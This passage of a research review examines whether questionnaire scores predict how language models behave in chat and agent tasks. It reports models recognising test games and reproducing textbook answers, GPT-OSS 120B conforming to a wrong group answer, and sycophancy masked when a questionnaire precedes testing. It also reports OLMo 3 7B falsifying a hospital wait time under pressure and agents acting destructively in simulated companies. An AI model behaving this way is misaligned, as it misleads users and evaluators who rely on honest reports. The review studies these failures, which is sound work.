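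In the September 2026 revision of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), researchers gave six current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, the instructions from 576 simulation studies and asked them to infer each study's purpose. The models were right in 65.2% of cases overall and in about 95% for studies of bargaining, which include both games. In a pilot with only 39 papers, older models such as GPT-4o had been right in 50.8% of cases. The paper concludes that the problem of models recognising experiments grows as they improve, but part of the increase could come from the choice of studies.

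### Ways to test for contamination

Researchers can check in several ways whether recognition affects the answers.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to name the game | Whether the model has the knowledge | Whether it uses that knowledge when nobody asks |
| Use unpublished items | Whether the score depends on remembered wording | Whether the model infers the construct from the new wording |
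| Compare published and new parallel forms | How much the published form changes the score | Whether both forms measure the same thing |
| Alter the payoffs | Whether choices follow the payoffs or a famous answer | Whether a preference or a learned rule guides the new choices |
| Name the experiment in the prompt | How much the name changes behaviour | Whether the name works as an instruction |
| Keep the payoffs but change the story | Whether behaviour survives without the textbook form | Whether the story gives a good reason to act differently |

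Asking a model whether it recognises a test item or game probably overstates how often recognition matters, because the question prompts the model to look for a match. Reading its reasoning may understate this, because a model can recognise a game without mentioning it. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used another model to check the written reasoning of ten models for signs that they had recognised a test and changed their behaviour, and found such signs in only 0.34% of samples. That check could also miss cases where a model recognised the game but didn't conclude that somebody was testing it.

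Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, varied whether the prompt named the experiment in a text version of Solomon Asch's conformity study. Five scripted participants gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the model answered. About 37% of people's answers in such studies follow the group. Without a persona, GPT-OSS 120B never followed the group when the prompt described a routine group task, but did so 83% of the time when the prompt called it an Asch replication. It sometimes stated the correct length and then gave the group's answer. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B hardly ever followed the group in either condition.

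The experiment's name might have acted as an instruction to reproduce its famous result. Bose suggests testing this by giving the wrong name, but hasn't done so yet. However, naming an experiment didn't always produce that result. GPT-OSS 120B never showed a meaningful sunk-cost effect (the human tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent), even when the prompt named it.

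Bose also replaced the familiar lines with invented symbols. When Bose named the experiment and added a persona that valued group harmony, Llama 3.3 70B conformed 46% of the time with lines but only 4% with symbols. This suggests that the model's behaviour depended on the familiar version, though the symbols were also harder for the Llama models to match.

Changing a game's payoffs can show more directly whether a model is recalling its answers. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes models that solve textbook games perfectly but do much worse on newly generated payoff tables. Recall may also be why Phi 4 and Gemma 3 explained their offers in Cook and colleagues' dictator game as if they were playing the better-known ultimatum game.

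### The same payoffs in a different story

Two versions of a game are payoff-equivalent if the actions in one can be matched to those in the other so that every combination leads to the same payoffs. In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari (2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 payoff-equivalent versions of four games, set in different stories. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) later read the cooperation rates off the published charts for *Same Game, Different Story*, so their figures are approximate.

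| GPT-4's cooperation rate | Business meeting | Conversation between friends |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 99% |
| Snowdrift | 0% | 99% |
| Stag hunt | 82% | 100% |
| Prisoner's delight | 100% | 100% |

Cooperating always earns a player more in prisoner's delight, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4's choices depended strongly on the payoffs in the business meeting, but among friends it cooperated almost every time in all four games. Llama 2's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 3% in the business meeting to 91% among friends, and GPT-3.5's rose from 9% to 32%.

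These differences show that the cooperation rate in one story is a poor guide to the rate in another. They can't prove contamination, because friends have reasons to cooperate that business rivals lack.

Cobben and colleagues gave 15 models 490 prisoner's dilemmas about dangerous situations, such as an arms race in autonomous weapons. When the models saw only the story, both players cooperated in 47% of cases. When the researchers removed the story and gave most of the models only the payoffs, the models chose the textbook solution, not cooperating, 91% of the time. The bare payoffs may have led the models to repeat the textbook answer from their training data. But removing the story also left only points at stake, so a model that had cooperated to prevent a war might reasonably stop cooperating.

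It is hard to design a disguise that avoids this problem. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that strange symbols would hide a game's structure, and suggest inventing a completely new game. A new game would have no human results in the training data, but researchers would have to run it on people before they could say whether models behave like them.

### Norms learned from text

People also learn norms from others, and research can change how they behave. Barrie and Törnberg cite a finding that economics students are more likely than others to reach the outcome that theory predicts in coordination games. A strategy learned from a textbook is still a real strategy. Similarly, a model that learned from its training data to split money equally might follow that norm whenever it divides something. If it does, the fact that it recognises the dictator game is not evidence against a disposition to share.

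This argument is right that the origin of a behaviour doesn't matter, but the behaviour must also appear when the model doesn't recognise the test. GPT-OSS 120B's conformity fails this condition, since it disappeared when the prompt didn't name the experiment.

Knowledge of the literature also can't fully determine behaviour, because models presumably trained on much the same texts behave differently. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) makes this point about tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found an even wider spread among 25 models, from 1.5% cooperation for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Something in each model must favour cooperating or defecting, but it need not be reasoning, since the literature contains arguments for both.

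Affonso's games and the stories used by Cobben and colleagues were tested on some of the same models, so the results can be roughly compared. Affonso's games were plain and lasted ten rounds, so the last round is the closest match to a story with a single decision. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 56% of last rounds and 98% of the stories, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 0% and 9%. Both models kept their general tendency when the game was presented as a story instead of in its textbook form. But GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round of the plain games and 49% of the time in the stories.

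## Whether scores predict behaviour in conversation and laboratory tasks

A questionnaire score is useful if it predicts what a model does elsewhere, whatever produced the score. Prediction is also a large part of the case for using questionnaires with people. Broad traits predict single acts weakly, but *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) points out that people's Big Five scores predict mortality, divorce and success at work.

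Between September 2025 and June 2026, several research teams tested whether models' scores predict their behaviour. The first studies found that scores predicted behaviour poorly, and later studies examined whether this was due to the human traits, the test design or the models themselves.

### Big Five scores and four tasks

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 instruction-tuned models a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and stick to goals. The models ranged from Qwen 2.5 1.5B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and had no assigned character in the main experiment.

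The models then did four tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, they chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earned points and bad ones lost them. In a bias test, they matched words for two social groups, such as typically White and Black names, with words like "good" and "bad". In an honesty task, they answered factual questions and stated their confidence when answering and again on review. To measure sycophancy, the researchers had each model answer a moral dilemma, showed it the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion, and recorded whether it switched sides.

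Research on people gives an expected direction for many of the links between traits and tasks. For example, people with more self-regulation tend to take fewer risks. In the models, only about 24% of the links were statistically significant, but that is well above the roughly 5% expected by chance, so the scores weren't entirely unrelated to behaviour. Of the significant links, 52% went in the human direction, close to the 50% expected by chance, so the human names of the traits didn't help predict what a model would do.

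Some of the larger models did better. The links went in the same direction as in humans 82% of the time for Qwen3 235B, 68% for GPT-4o and 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though only Qwen's figure was clearly better than chance.

The researchers then told the models to be agreeable, and checked whether they could tell from a model's scores that it had received this instruction. With one version of the persona prompt, each extra standard deviation of self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had been given the instruction by about 52 (a logistic regression coefficient of 3.95). Each extra standard deviation of sycophancy multiplied those odds by 1.03, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The largest multiplier for sycophancy under any version of the prompt was about 1.4. A persona with strong self-regulation also changed the models' questionnaire answers but not how they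 played the card game.

Sycophancy is a debatable test of agreeableness, because a kind person can keep a moral view when somebody disagrees. The card game is a fairer test, since a character with strong self-control should presumably gamble less.

### Differences within a model and between models

Han and colleagues looked for correlations within each model. They ran every model with three system prompts, three temperatures and three repeats, then tested whether it behaved more agreeably in the settings where it scored higher for agreeableness on the questionnaire. In a default model, much of this variation is random, and chance differences in its questionnaire answers can't affect the card game, which takes place in a separate conversation.

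The test can therefore fail even if the questionnaire works. Suppose that model A always scores about 4.5 for agreeableness and helps 90% of the time, while model B scores about 3.0 and helps 60% of the time. The scores correctly rank the models by helpfulness. But within each model, the small variations in score from run to run are noise, so they don't correlate with helping. More stable dispositions vary less between runs, which makes them harder to detect with within-model correlations.

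A test could be good for choosing between two chatbots and useless for adjusting a system prompt, or the reverse. Someone choosing a chatbot needs a score that predicts how behaviour differs between models, while a developer adjusting a prompt needs one that predicts how behaviour varies within a single model.

### Prejudice and moral views

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026) compared 17 models with each other. They gave each model three established questionnaires, on sexism, racism and morality, without persona prompts. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and several sizes of Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

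The scores were moderately reliable. Most models gave the same answer at least 75% of the time when the prompt ended with a question mark instead of a colon. When the researchers rephrased the items, most models were about as consistent as people. Reversing the answer options changed more answers, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire. Scores on different tests also correlated roughly as they do in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (rank correlation 0.53).

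For each questionnaire, Jung and colleagues chose a matching task that people might give a chatbot. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and White people moving to ten American cities, and gave advice on moral dilemmas. The researchers ranked 16 of the 17 models on each questionnaire and its matching task, leaving out Centaur because it didn't follow the task instructions well enough. The two rankings agreed weakly at best. For sexism and racism, the models that looked least prejudiced on the questionnaire often looked most prejudiced in the task.

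Larger models in a family tended to have lower racism scores on the questionnaire but favour White users more when recommending neighbourhoods. The researchers scored each neighbourhood on income, unemployment and similar measures, and calculated how much better the recommendations to White users were. The gap was 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B, 1.83 for the 14B model, 2.66 for the 32B and 3.21 for the 72B.

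Differences in what models know could by themselves produce this negative correlation, so it doesn't have to mean that unprejudiced answers hide a prejudiced model. A model can steer Black users towards poorer areas only if it knows something about the areas. Gemma 3 1B had a gap of almost zero, perhaps because it knew too little about Chicago or Houston to discriminate. Larger models probably know more about neighbourhoods and also more about which answers to a racism questionnaire are acceptable. Even so, a company that chose the model with the lowest racism score might have got one of the worst for housing advice.

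The sexism result is weaker because of how the researchers scored the letters. They counted words from lists of stereotypically male and female language, and the "communal" list, which counts as female, includes "him" and "her" but not "his". Because "her" is the feminine equivalent of both "him" and "his", ordinary grammar makes letters about women look more communal. This would raise every model's score and could also change the ranking if some models use more pronouns than others.

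Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. They also suspect that the fixed answer scale contributes to the mismatch between test scores and behaviour, since people normally talk to chatbots in open-ended conversation.

### A questionnaire about what models do

Human questionnaires might fail to predict models' behaviour because they cover the wrong traits. Models differ in how often they refuse harmless requests or add unwanted disclaimers, but perhaps not much in how outgoing they are. Contreras (2026) tested this explanation in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, using 300 new items about such habits.

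Twenty-five default models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, answered every item 30 times. Factor analysis of the 240 items with an agreement scale produced five factors:

- Responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the request
- Deference: staying within the request and withholding judgement
- Guardedness: being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests
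- Boldness: giving original and confident opinions
- Verbosity: adding disclaimers, introductions and offers of further help

Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for each factor, and nearly the same factors appeared in both halves of the data. Factors from human personality tests, such as extraversion, had failed similar checks of internal structure in several earlier studies, so the new items removed one plausible reason for poor prediction.

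Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to 20 ordinary requests that gave models a chance to show these habits. Three language models rated all of the replies, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The table shows how the scores for the 25 models correlated.

| Factor | Self-report and people's ratings | Reliability of people's ratings | Corrected correlation | Self-report and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
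| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.31 | −0.18 | 0.14 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.62 | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 | −0.11 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

The average correlation between models' self-reports and people's ratings was 0.09. The mismatch on guardedness is the most informative, because people's ratings were most reliable for that trait. Claude Opus 4.6 scored far below the average model on self-reported guardedness but slightly above it in people's ratings. Llama 4 Maverick scored slightly below average on self-report but far above it in people's ratings.

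Song and colleagues had also found that human questionnaires agreed with each other better than with models' replies to users. The failure therefore extends beyond human traits, but it may still depend on the format. Contreras also wrote items that described a situation and offered four possible responses, and the models' ranking on these was unrelated to their ranking on the agreement scale (a correlation of −0.07).

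### Correcting for unreliable ratings

A low correlation can come from noisy measurement instead of a weak relationship. If r is the observed correlation, and the two measures have reliabilities R₁ and R₂, the estimated correlation without the noise is

r / √(R₁ × R₂)

For verbosity, the self-reports had a reliability close to 1, but people's ratings had a reliability of only 0.31. Even a perfect relationship would therefore have produced a correlation of about √0.31, or 0.56. The observed correlation of 0.40 is 71% of that maximum, so the corrected correlation is 0.71. For guardedness, dividing the observed correlation of −0.14 by √0.62 gives −0.18, so noise can't explain why the self-reports failed to predict people's ratings.

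The correction also widens the confidence interval. For verbosity, the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70 before correction. Dividing both ends by 0.56 gives −0.32 to 1.25, although no correlation can exceed 1. The 0.71 is therefore only a best guess, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight negative relationship to a perfect positive one.

It is also unclear what the verbosity scale predicts. Models' self-rated verbosity barely correlated with how many words they wrote (0.12) and correlated more strongly with how often they offered further help (0.35). People may have been reacting more to unrequested extras than to length.

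### What 25 models can show

Twenty-five models is a small sample for estimating a correlation. Contreras calculates that a study would need about 50 models to have an 80% chance of getting a significant result if the true correlation were 0.40. By the same standard, it would need nearly 200 for a correlation of 0.20, which is roughly how well a broad trait predicts a specific behaviour in people. Jung and colleagues had 16 models, so only correlations of about 0.5 or more could reach significance. The models also aren't independent, since several are different sizes of model from one family.

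Averaging over the five factors cancels out some of the errors. Contreras's average is 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18, so the upper end is close to 0.20. If the standard is how well a broad trait predicts one specific behaviour, the study can't show that models fall far short of people. But people rated many replies from each model, which is more like judging somebody's personality from their writing. Serapio-García and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.38 for that in people, and the average for models is clearly lower.

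### When models judge models

Paying people to rate thousands of replies is expensive, so researchers often have language models do it. For responsiveness, however, the tested models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. A researcher who used only model judges would have concluded that the responsiveness scale works.

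The judges rated all the replies and people rated only some, so people's averages were noisier. But correcting for that raises the 0.18 only to 0.26. Differences in length, formatting and exclamation marks didn't explain the gap either. The judges and the tested models may have learned a similar idea of a good assistant. A model that describes itself in those terms would then also write replies that the judges rate as fitting that description. Adding more judges wouldn't solve this if they all share the same idea.

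The evidence for a special link between self-reports and judges is suggestive at best. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was just significant (p = 0.04) without correction for the number of tests, and it appeared for only one of five factors. The risk of shared taste also depends on what the judge has to decide. There is much more room for it in judging whether a reply is "responsive" than in checking whether advice supports a particular action. Jung and colleagues used GPT-4o for the latter, and it matched human labels in 88 of 100 cases.

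### Intentions instead of traits

Broad traits predict specific acts poorly in people too, so Kocielnik and colleagues asked models about the act itself. In June 2026 they reported results for 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B, on the four tasks that Han and colleagues had used. Some researchers worked on both studies.

The new questions followed the Theory of Planned Behaviour. Each set asked about one of two policies for a task. For sycophancy, the policies were to judge independently or to defer when uncertain. The model rated its intention to follow the policy, its attitude towards it, the outside pressure to follow it and its control over doing so. Depending on the condition, the model then did the task in the same conversation or in a new one with no record of its answers. The prompts contained no instruction to be consistent.

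The table shows the average correlation within a model between its answers and how closely its behaviour followed the policy. No model had a persona prompt.

| Task | Scale | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | Intention | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Bias test | Intention | −0.59 | −0.66 |

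In the same conversation, the correlations averaged 0.40 across the first three tasks, where a person would choose deliberately. The human average for intentions is close to that, at 0.47. Correlations for the Big Five were no higher than 0.07 on those tasks. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, only three gave significant correlations, when chance alone would produce about four, and two of the three were in the wrong direction.

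Specific questions did much better than the Big Five under identical conditions, which seems to settle the objection about broad traits. But the table reports only the scale that predicted best for each task, so the results look somewhat better than they are. The 0.67 for honesty also comes from attitudes, so it isn't directly comparable with the human figure for intentions.

Scores predicted behaviour much less well when the tests and tasks were in separate conversations. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still had a significantly positive correlation across the tasks, at 0.65 and 0.66. The correlation for Qwen3 235B, which had stood out in the earlier study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

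### Why agreement in one conversation can mislead

If a model has just agreed that it intends to judge independently, the question and its answer are still in its context when a user disagrees. The model can then act independently to stay consistent with that text, even if it has no lasting tendency to do so. Psychologists call this kind of influence "priming".

The sycophancy results fit priming well. The models' questionnaire answers were fairly similar in both conditions (correlation 0.59), but their behaviour was not (−0.02). After answering questions about judging independently, the models almost never gave way to the user. When the task was in a separate conversation from the questionnaire, several gave way 75 to 100% of the time. Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 reversed their behaviour almost completely.

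The questionnaire changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict. A company that tested for sycophancy straight after such a questionnaire could conclude that its model resists pressure from users, and release it even though it usually gives in.

Neither condition matches the human case exactly. People usually act some time after they state an intention, as in the separate conversations, but they may remember what they said, while a model in a new conversation has no access to its earlier answers. Still, most users never give a chatbot a questionnaire first, so the separate conversations are the better guide to ordinary use.

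It is unclear whether the question or the model's own answer primes its later behaviour. Researchers could test this by inserting answers that the model didn't give. If a model deferred after an inserted promise to defer, its behaviour would come from the text of the conversation rather than from its own intention.

### Two policies and 54 data points

The correlations for each model are based on about 54 observations, from 27 settings and two policies, which makes them look more precise than they are. Suppose a model rates its intention to judge independently at 5 and its intention to defer at 2 in every setting. If it never gives way to the user, it follows the first policy perfectly and the second not at all. The correlation is then exactly 1, although nothing changed between settings. It shows only that the model preferred one policy and acted on it.

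That is a real success, but it is closer to one correct prediction than to 54. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that the sycophancy correlations depend on the contrast between policies. Some individual results seem to depend on it too, such as Claude Haiku 4.5's correlation of −0.97 on the bias test. If most of the variation comes from the two policies, the published confidence intervals are too narrow, and each task provides only about 11 predictions that were either right or wrong.

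Most models' stated intention was to categorise people without bias, but they then made stereotyped associations in both conditions. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this with people who try to suppress a prejudice and end up showing more of it. But the correlation would be negative even without such effort if a model had learned to give acceptable answers and its associations had not changed.

Honesty is the best candidate for a link between scores and behaviour that holds outside a single conversation. The researchers still call this finding provisional, because the two honesty policies aren't opposites and so can't be used to check cleanly whether models simply tend to agree.

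They also report that differences between models' self-reports track differences in their behaviour, and suggest using questionnaires to choose a model. This is hard to reconcile with the results from Jung and colleagues and from Contreras. Questions that name the behaviour may work better for comparing models, but 11 models are too few to tell.

### When an assigned character does change behaviour

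Kocielnik and colleagues also had the models play 30 different characters, in case the default models lacked a stable identity across conversations. Playing characters made the self-reports more stable in 75% of model-task combinations. But all nine models that had failed in separate conversations still failed, and the correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

*When artificial minds negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this, because the characters that models played in the ultimatum game changed behaviour dramatically. The study tested 17 open models with 1 to 20 billion parameters. The prompt assigned each model a level, from 1 to 5, of the Dark Factor of Personality, which is what selfish, manipulative and callous people have in common. Each level came with a description, and the models never took a questionnaire. At level 1 the character puts fairness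 and cooperation before personal gain, and at level 5 it ruthlessly pursues its own interests.

As proposers, the models could split 40 euros equally or keep 32 and offer 8. The share of equal offers fell from 91% at level 1 to 17% at level 5. Among people who had taken a real questionnaire on the trait, it fell from 90% to 34%. All 17 models became less fair at higher levels.

The description nearly tells the model what to choose, though. A character who puts fairness first should pick the equal split, and a ruthless one should pick the other. Telling a model to be agreeable gives it much less guidance on whether to change its mind about a moral dilemma. Prompts, like questions, work better when they are about the behaviour itself.

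As responders, the models had to accept or reject an offer of 8 euros out of 40. Acceptance rose from 69% at level 1 to 92% at level 3, then fell to 75% at level 5. The paper's human data clearly show that people with darker personalities rejected such offers far more often, although its introduction states the opposite in places. Unlike acceptance, the share of the models' explanations that mentioned fairness changed steadily, falling from 89% to 9% across the levels.

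Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the models adopted the character's language but not its motives. That may be right, but the flat acceptance rate is weak evidence for it. A cooperative character can accept 8 euros to avoid conflict, and a selfish one can accept because 8 euros is more than nothing. The models' explanations suggest that they made the same choice for different reasons.

In a follow-up with five of the models, the researchers spelled out in the prompt what each character would think about the offer. The fair character felt compelled to respond to greed even at a cost, and the ruthless one saw no point in turning down money. Darker characters then accepted more often, with a correlation of 0.46 between trait level and acceptance, compared with −0.29 for the same models before. So the models could match the choice to the character once the prompt explained how the two were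 connected. But this made them less like people, whose acceptance falls as the trait rises.

Ferraz and colleagues also ran a small check on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1. As proposers, both models always split the money equally at levels 1 and 2 and never at levels 3 to 5. As a responder, GPT-5.1 accepted every offer, whatever personality it was given. If a developer gives such a model a tough personality for negotiations, it may therefore make tough offers but still accept bad ones.

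## Whether scores predict behaviour when models act as agents

If a chatbot gives in too easily, the user gets a bad reply and can ignore it. An agent can search the web, run code, send messages and change files over many steps with less supervision, so its tendencies can have consequences before anyone reads its output. Kocielnik and colleagues warn that their four short tasks may provide little evidence about how models behave as agents.

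Several features of agentic work could keep a score from predicting behaviour. Somebody else sets the goal, so an agent that bargains hard for a client may only be following instructions. The context grows with every step, and after an hour the next action may depend on thousands of lines of tool output that look nothing like a questionnaire. The model also runs inside a *harness*, the software that gives it tools, stores its history and controls when it stops. Almost any model will look conscientious if its harness requires a plan before every action.

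According to the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models that do well on tests of moral judgement can still act destructively in simulated companies when their goals conflict or others put pressure on them. The evidence comes from stress tests in hypothetical settings, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Looking for traits in records of agents' work

Agents leave a complete record of their messages and actions, called a trajectory, whereas psychologists can rarely watch everything a person does at work. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) searched trajectories for traits without choosing the traits in advance.

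The researchers collected 345,667 public trajectories from 21 benchmarks, covering software engineering, research, customer service and other work. They removed unsuitable runs and kept at most 30 for each combination of model, task and harness, which left 27,803 trajectories from 80 models and 50 harnesses. The models ranged from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, and each worked under its harness's own instructions. These are benchmark runs, although the paper calls them "real-world", and slightly over half come from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks.

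The researchers computed 318 features for each trajectory. For 211 of them, another model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled every step with behaviours such as planning, retrieving information or evaluating a result. These features measured how often each behaviour occurred, which other behaviours it occurred with, what followed it and when it happened. The other 107 features came from LIWC-22, a program that counts words in categories such as pronouns, politeness and positive emotion.

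They then estimated how much each task and each harness raised or lowered a feature and subtracted those effects. A feature had to pass three filters to count as a possible trait:

| Filter | What it checks | Minimum | Features left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Whether two random halves of a model's runs on one task give similar averages | 0.70 | 179 |
| Consistency | Whether models that are high on one task are also high on others | 0.30 | 118 |
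| Difference between models | What share of the variation between runs comes from the model | 0.10 | 79 |

The last minimum is low. If the model accounts for only 10% of the variation, a single run says very little about it. But the average of n runs has a reliability of

0.10n / (1 + 0.10(n − 1))

which is 0.77 for 30 runs. A weak tendency can therefore become a clear difference between models once there are enough runs.

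Factor analysis reduced the 79 features to six factors, two from the labelled actions and four from the word counts:

- Planful: stating the next step at almost every turn
- Deliberate: analysing each result before acting on it
- Talkative: writing full sentences instead of terse notes
- Responsible: using words such as "we", "you" and "please"
- Energetic: narrating its own checks with phrases like "Great, I can see"
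- Absolutist: using negations and words such as "never" and "always"

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were among the most planful models, and GPT-5.1 was the least planful. When the researchers repeated the analysis 12 times, leaving out a different type of task each time, the planful and deliberate factors were almost unchanged. The absolutist factor was the least stable.

Planfulness correlated at 0.38 with success on the tasks. This doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that planfulness directly helps, because newer models also tended to be more planful (a correlation of 0.42) and are probably better at the tasks for other reasons.

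### Why the Big Five scores didn't match

Zhao and colleagues compared the six factors with the models' self-reported Big Five scores. The correlations averaged 0.11 in absolute value, and none was significant after correcting for the number of tests. Extraversion correlated at 0.07 with the energetic factor, and conscientiousness at 0.12 with the planful factor. Agreeableness correlated at −0.20 with the responsible factor, though a positive correlation was expected.

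The reported p-values imply that this comparison included about 65 models. With that many models, 30 correlations would average about 0.10 in absolute value even if every true correlation were zero, so the questionnaire scores had almost no detectable relation to behaviour. But the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for extraversion and the energetic factor runs from about −0.18 to 0.31, which includes both the human figure of 0.20 for broad traits and the paper's benchmark of 0.30. For agreeableness, the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.05, which rules out a link of human size in the expected direction.

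That pair is a poor match, though. An agreeable colleague might never write "please" in a log file, and a model that often says "we" might ignore what the user wants. The energetic factor has a similar problem, since "Great" before every tool call may be just a verbal habit. The planful factor is closer to conscientiousness, but a model that plans carefully once and then carries out the plan, as a conscientious person does, would score low on it.

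The action labels are also rough. On 56 steps labelled by both GPT-OSS-120B and a person, agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.30 overall and 0.22 for planning. Random labelling errors would make stable differences harder to find, so they can't easily explain the many differences found. Consistent errors are a bigger worry, because if GPT-OSS-120B tends to label one model's way of writing as planning, that model will seem to plan more on every task.

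The paper also doesn't describe how the models took the questionnaire, including the wording, the number of items per prompt and the number of repeats. Without these details, nobody can tell how much of each score was response bias or noise, and therefore whether the scores could have predicted behaviour.

So the study is weak evidence that no Big Five test could predict what agents do, but much better evidence that models have lasting tendencies that these scores missed. A model that answers questionnaires erratically probably still has a consistent way of working.

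### Asking models about their working habits

Questions about work habits might predict an agent's behaviour better than questions about extraversion. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentHabit* with 23 habits, such as whether an agent asks for missing information or silently makes assumptions. They ran 18 models three times on each of 86 everyday tasks, with web search, a Python tool, a simulated user and the same system prompt.

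The models' habits were recognisable across tasks. The researchers built a profile of each model from half of the tasks and compared it with all the models' profiles from the other half. The closest profile belonged to the same model 90% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. The models shared a system prompt, which makes the comparison between them fair, but the result doesn't show whether their profiles would be similar under a different prompt.

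Fourteen of the models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemma 4 31B, also answered a multiple-choice question about each habit ten times, with the options shuffled. A model's most frequent answer matched its most common behaviour on 50.9% of the habits, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Individual models ranged from 34.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 69.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

Even this modest success may not show self-knowledge. If most models handle a conflict between requirements the same way, a model could get that question right by describing a typical assistant. A stricter test would check whether Claude's answers fit Claude's behaviour better than they fit GPT's.

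Prompts also changed some habits much more than others. When Song and colleagues told Gemma 4 31B to adopt its rarest behaviour on each habit, heavy use of decorative symbols rose from 16.5% to 98.4% of runs, but the average rate of the requested behaviours across all 23 habits rose only from 3.6% to 23.0%. A persona prompt that transforms a model's questionnaire answers could therefore leave most of its working habits unchanged.

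### Stated values and moral judgement

A second line of research compares what models endorse with what they choose. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, a 40-item questionnaire about ten values such as benevolence, power and tradition. The models had no assigned character in this part. They then answered 15,000 multiple-choice questions about 3,000 problems people posted on Reddit. Each option was meant to express a different value.

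For each model, the researchers compared how important it rated the ten values on the questionnaire with how often it chose the matching options. The correlation was 0.32 for models and 0.41 for 47 people who did a shorter version. The researchers call this a knowledge-action gap, but the "action" is picking one of four pieces of advice. One problem came from a parent whose ex-partner planned to introduce their son to a new girlfriend. The options included proposing a meeting to clarify their agreement and using one's position as a parent to insist on being consulted. A model could choose the first because it is better advice, however highly it rated power on the questionnaire.

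The ten models also chose almost identically, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. The 0.32 is therefore closer to one result than to ten independent ones, and a correlation across only ten values is very imprecise. Because the models' choices differ so little, there is also almost no variation for their questionnaire scores to predict.

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares how a model acts in a case with its own verdict on that case. In one case, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency wait is 38 minutes, and a bonus that covers three jobs, including Dana's, depends on reporting less than 30. The model judged what Dana should do in one conversation and acted as Dana in another. OLMo 3 7B consistently judged that reporting the honest figure was right, but it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

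In about a fifth of the cases that passed a screening, OLMo 3 7B took an action it had judged wrong, a higher rate than in versions without the pressure. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B also had a gap, while Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-OSS-20B and Tulu 3 had none that the test could detect. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B start from the same base model, so the difference between them must come from later training.

Part of the gap between judging and acting may arise because the judging model could reason first, while the acting model had to reply with a single letter. The gap narrowed when the acting model reasoned about the stakes before choosing. The models were also small and chose from listed options, but the paired cases with and without pressure are a good design to reuse for agents.

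### Separating preferences from mistakes

An agent that takes too much from a shared resource may not care about anyone else, or it may not foresee that the resource will run out. Abels and colleagues tried to estimate both possibilities together. They assumed that a model values an outcome according to

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE

where X is the model's own money, Y is the other player's money and E is an environmental benefit. The weight on money is m, and a is the share of it that goes to the other player. The weights q and e are for inequality and the environment.

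In one of the games, each token a player contributes returns less than a token to that player but more than a token to the two players combined. Suppose it returns 0.4 to the giver and 0.8 to the partner, so the giver loses 0.6 overall. If only money matters, a model that puts weight a on its partner's payoff and 1 − a on its own should contribute when 0.8a is more than 0.6(1 − a), which is when a is above 0.43. A model with an a of 0.5 should contribute everything, and one with an a of 0 should contribute nothing.

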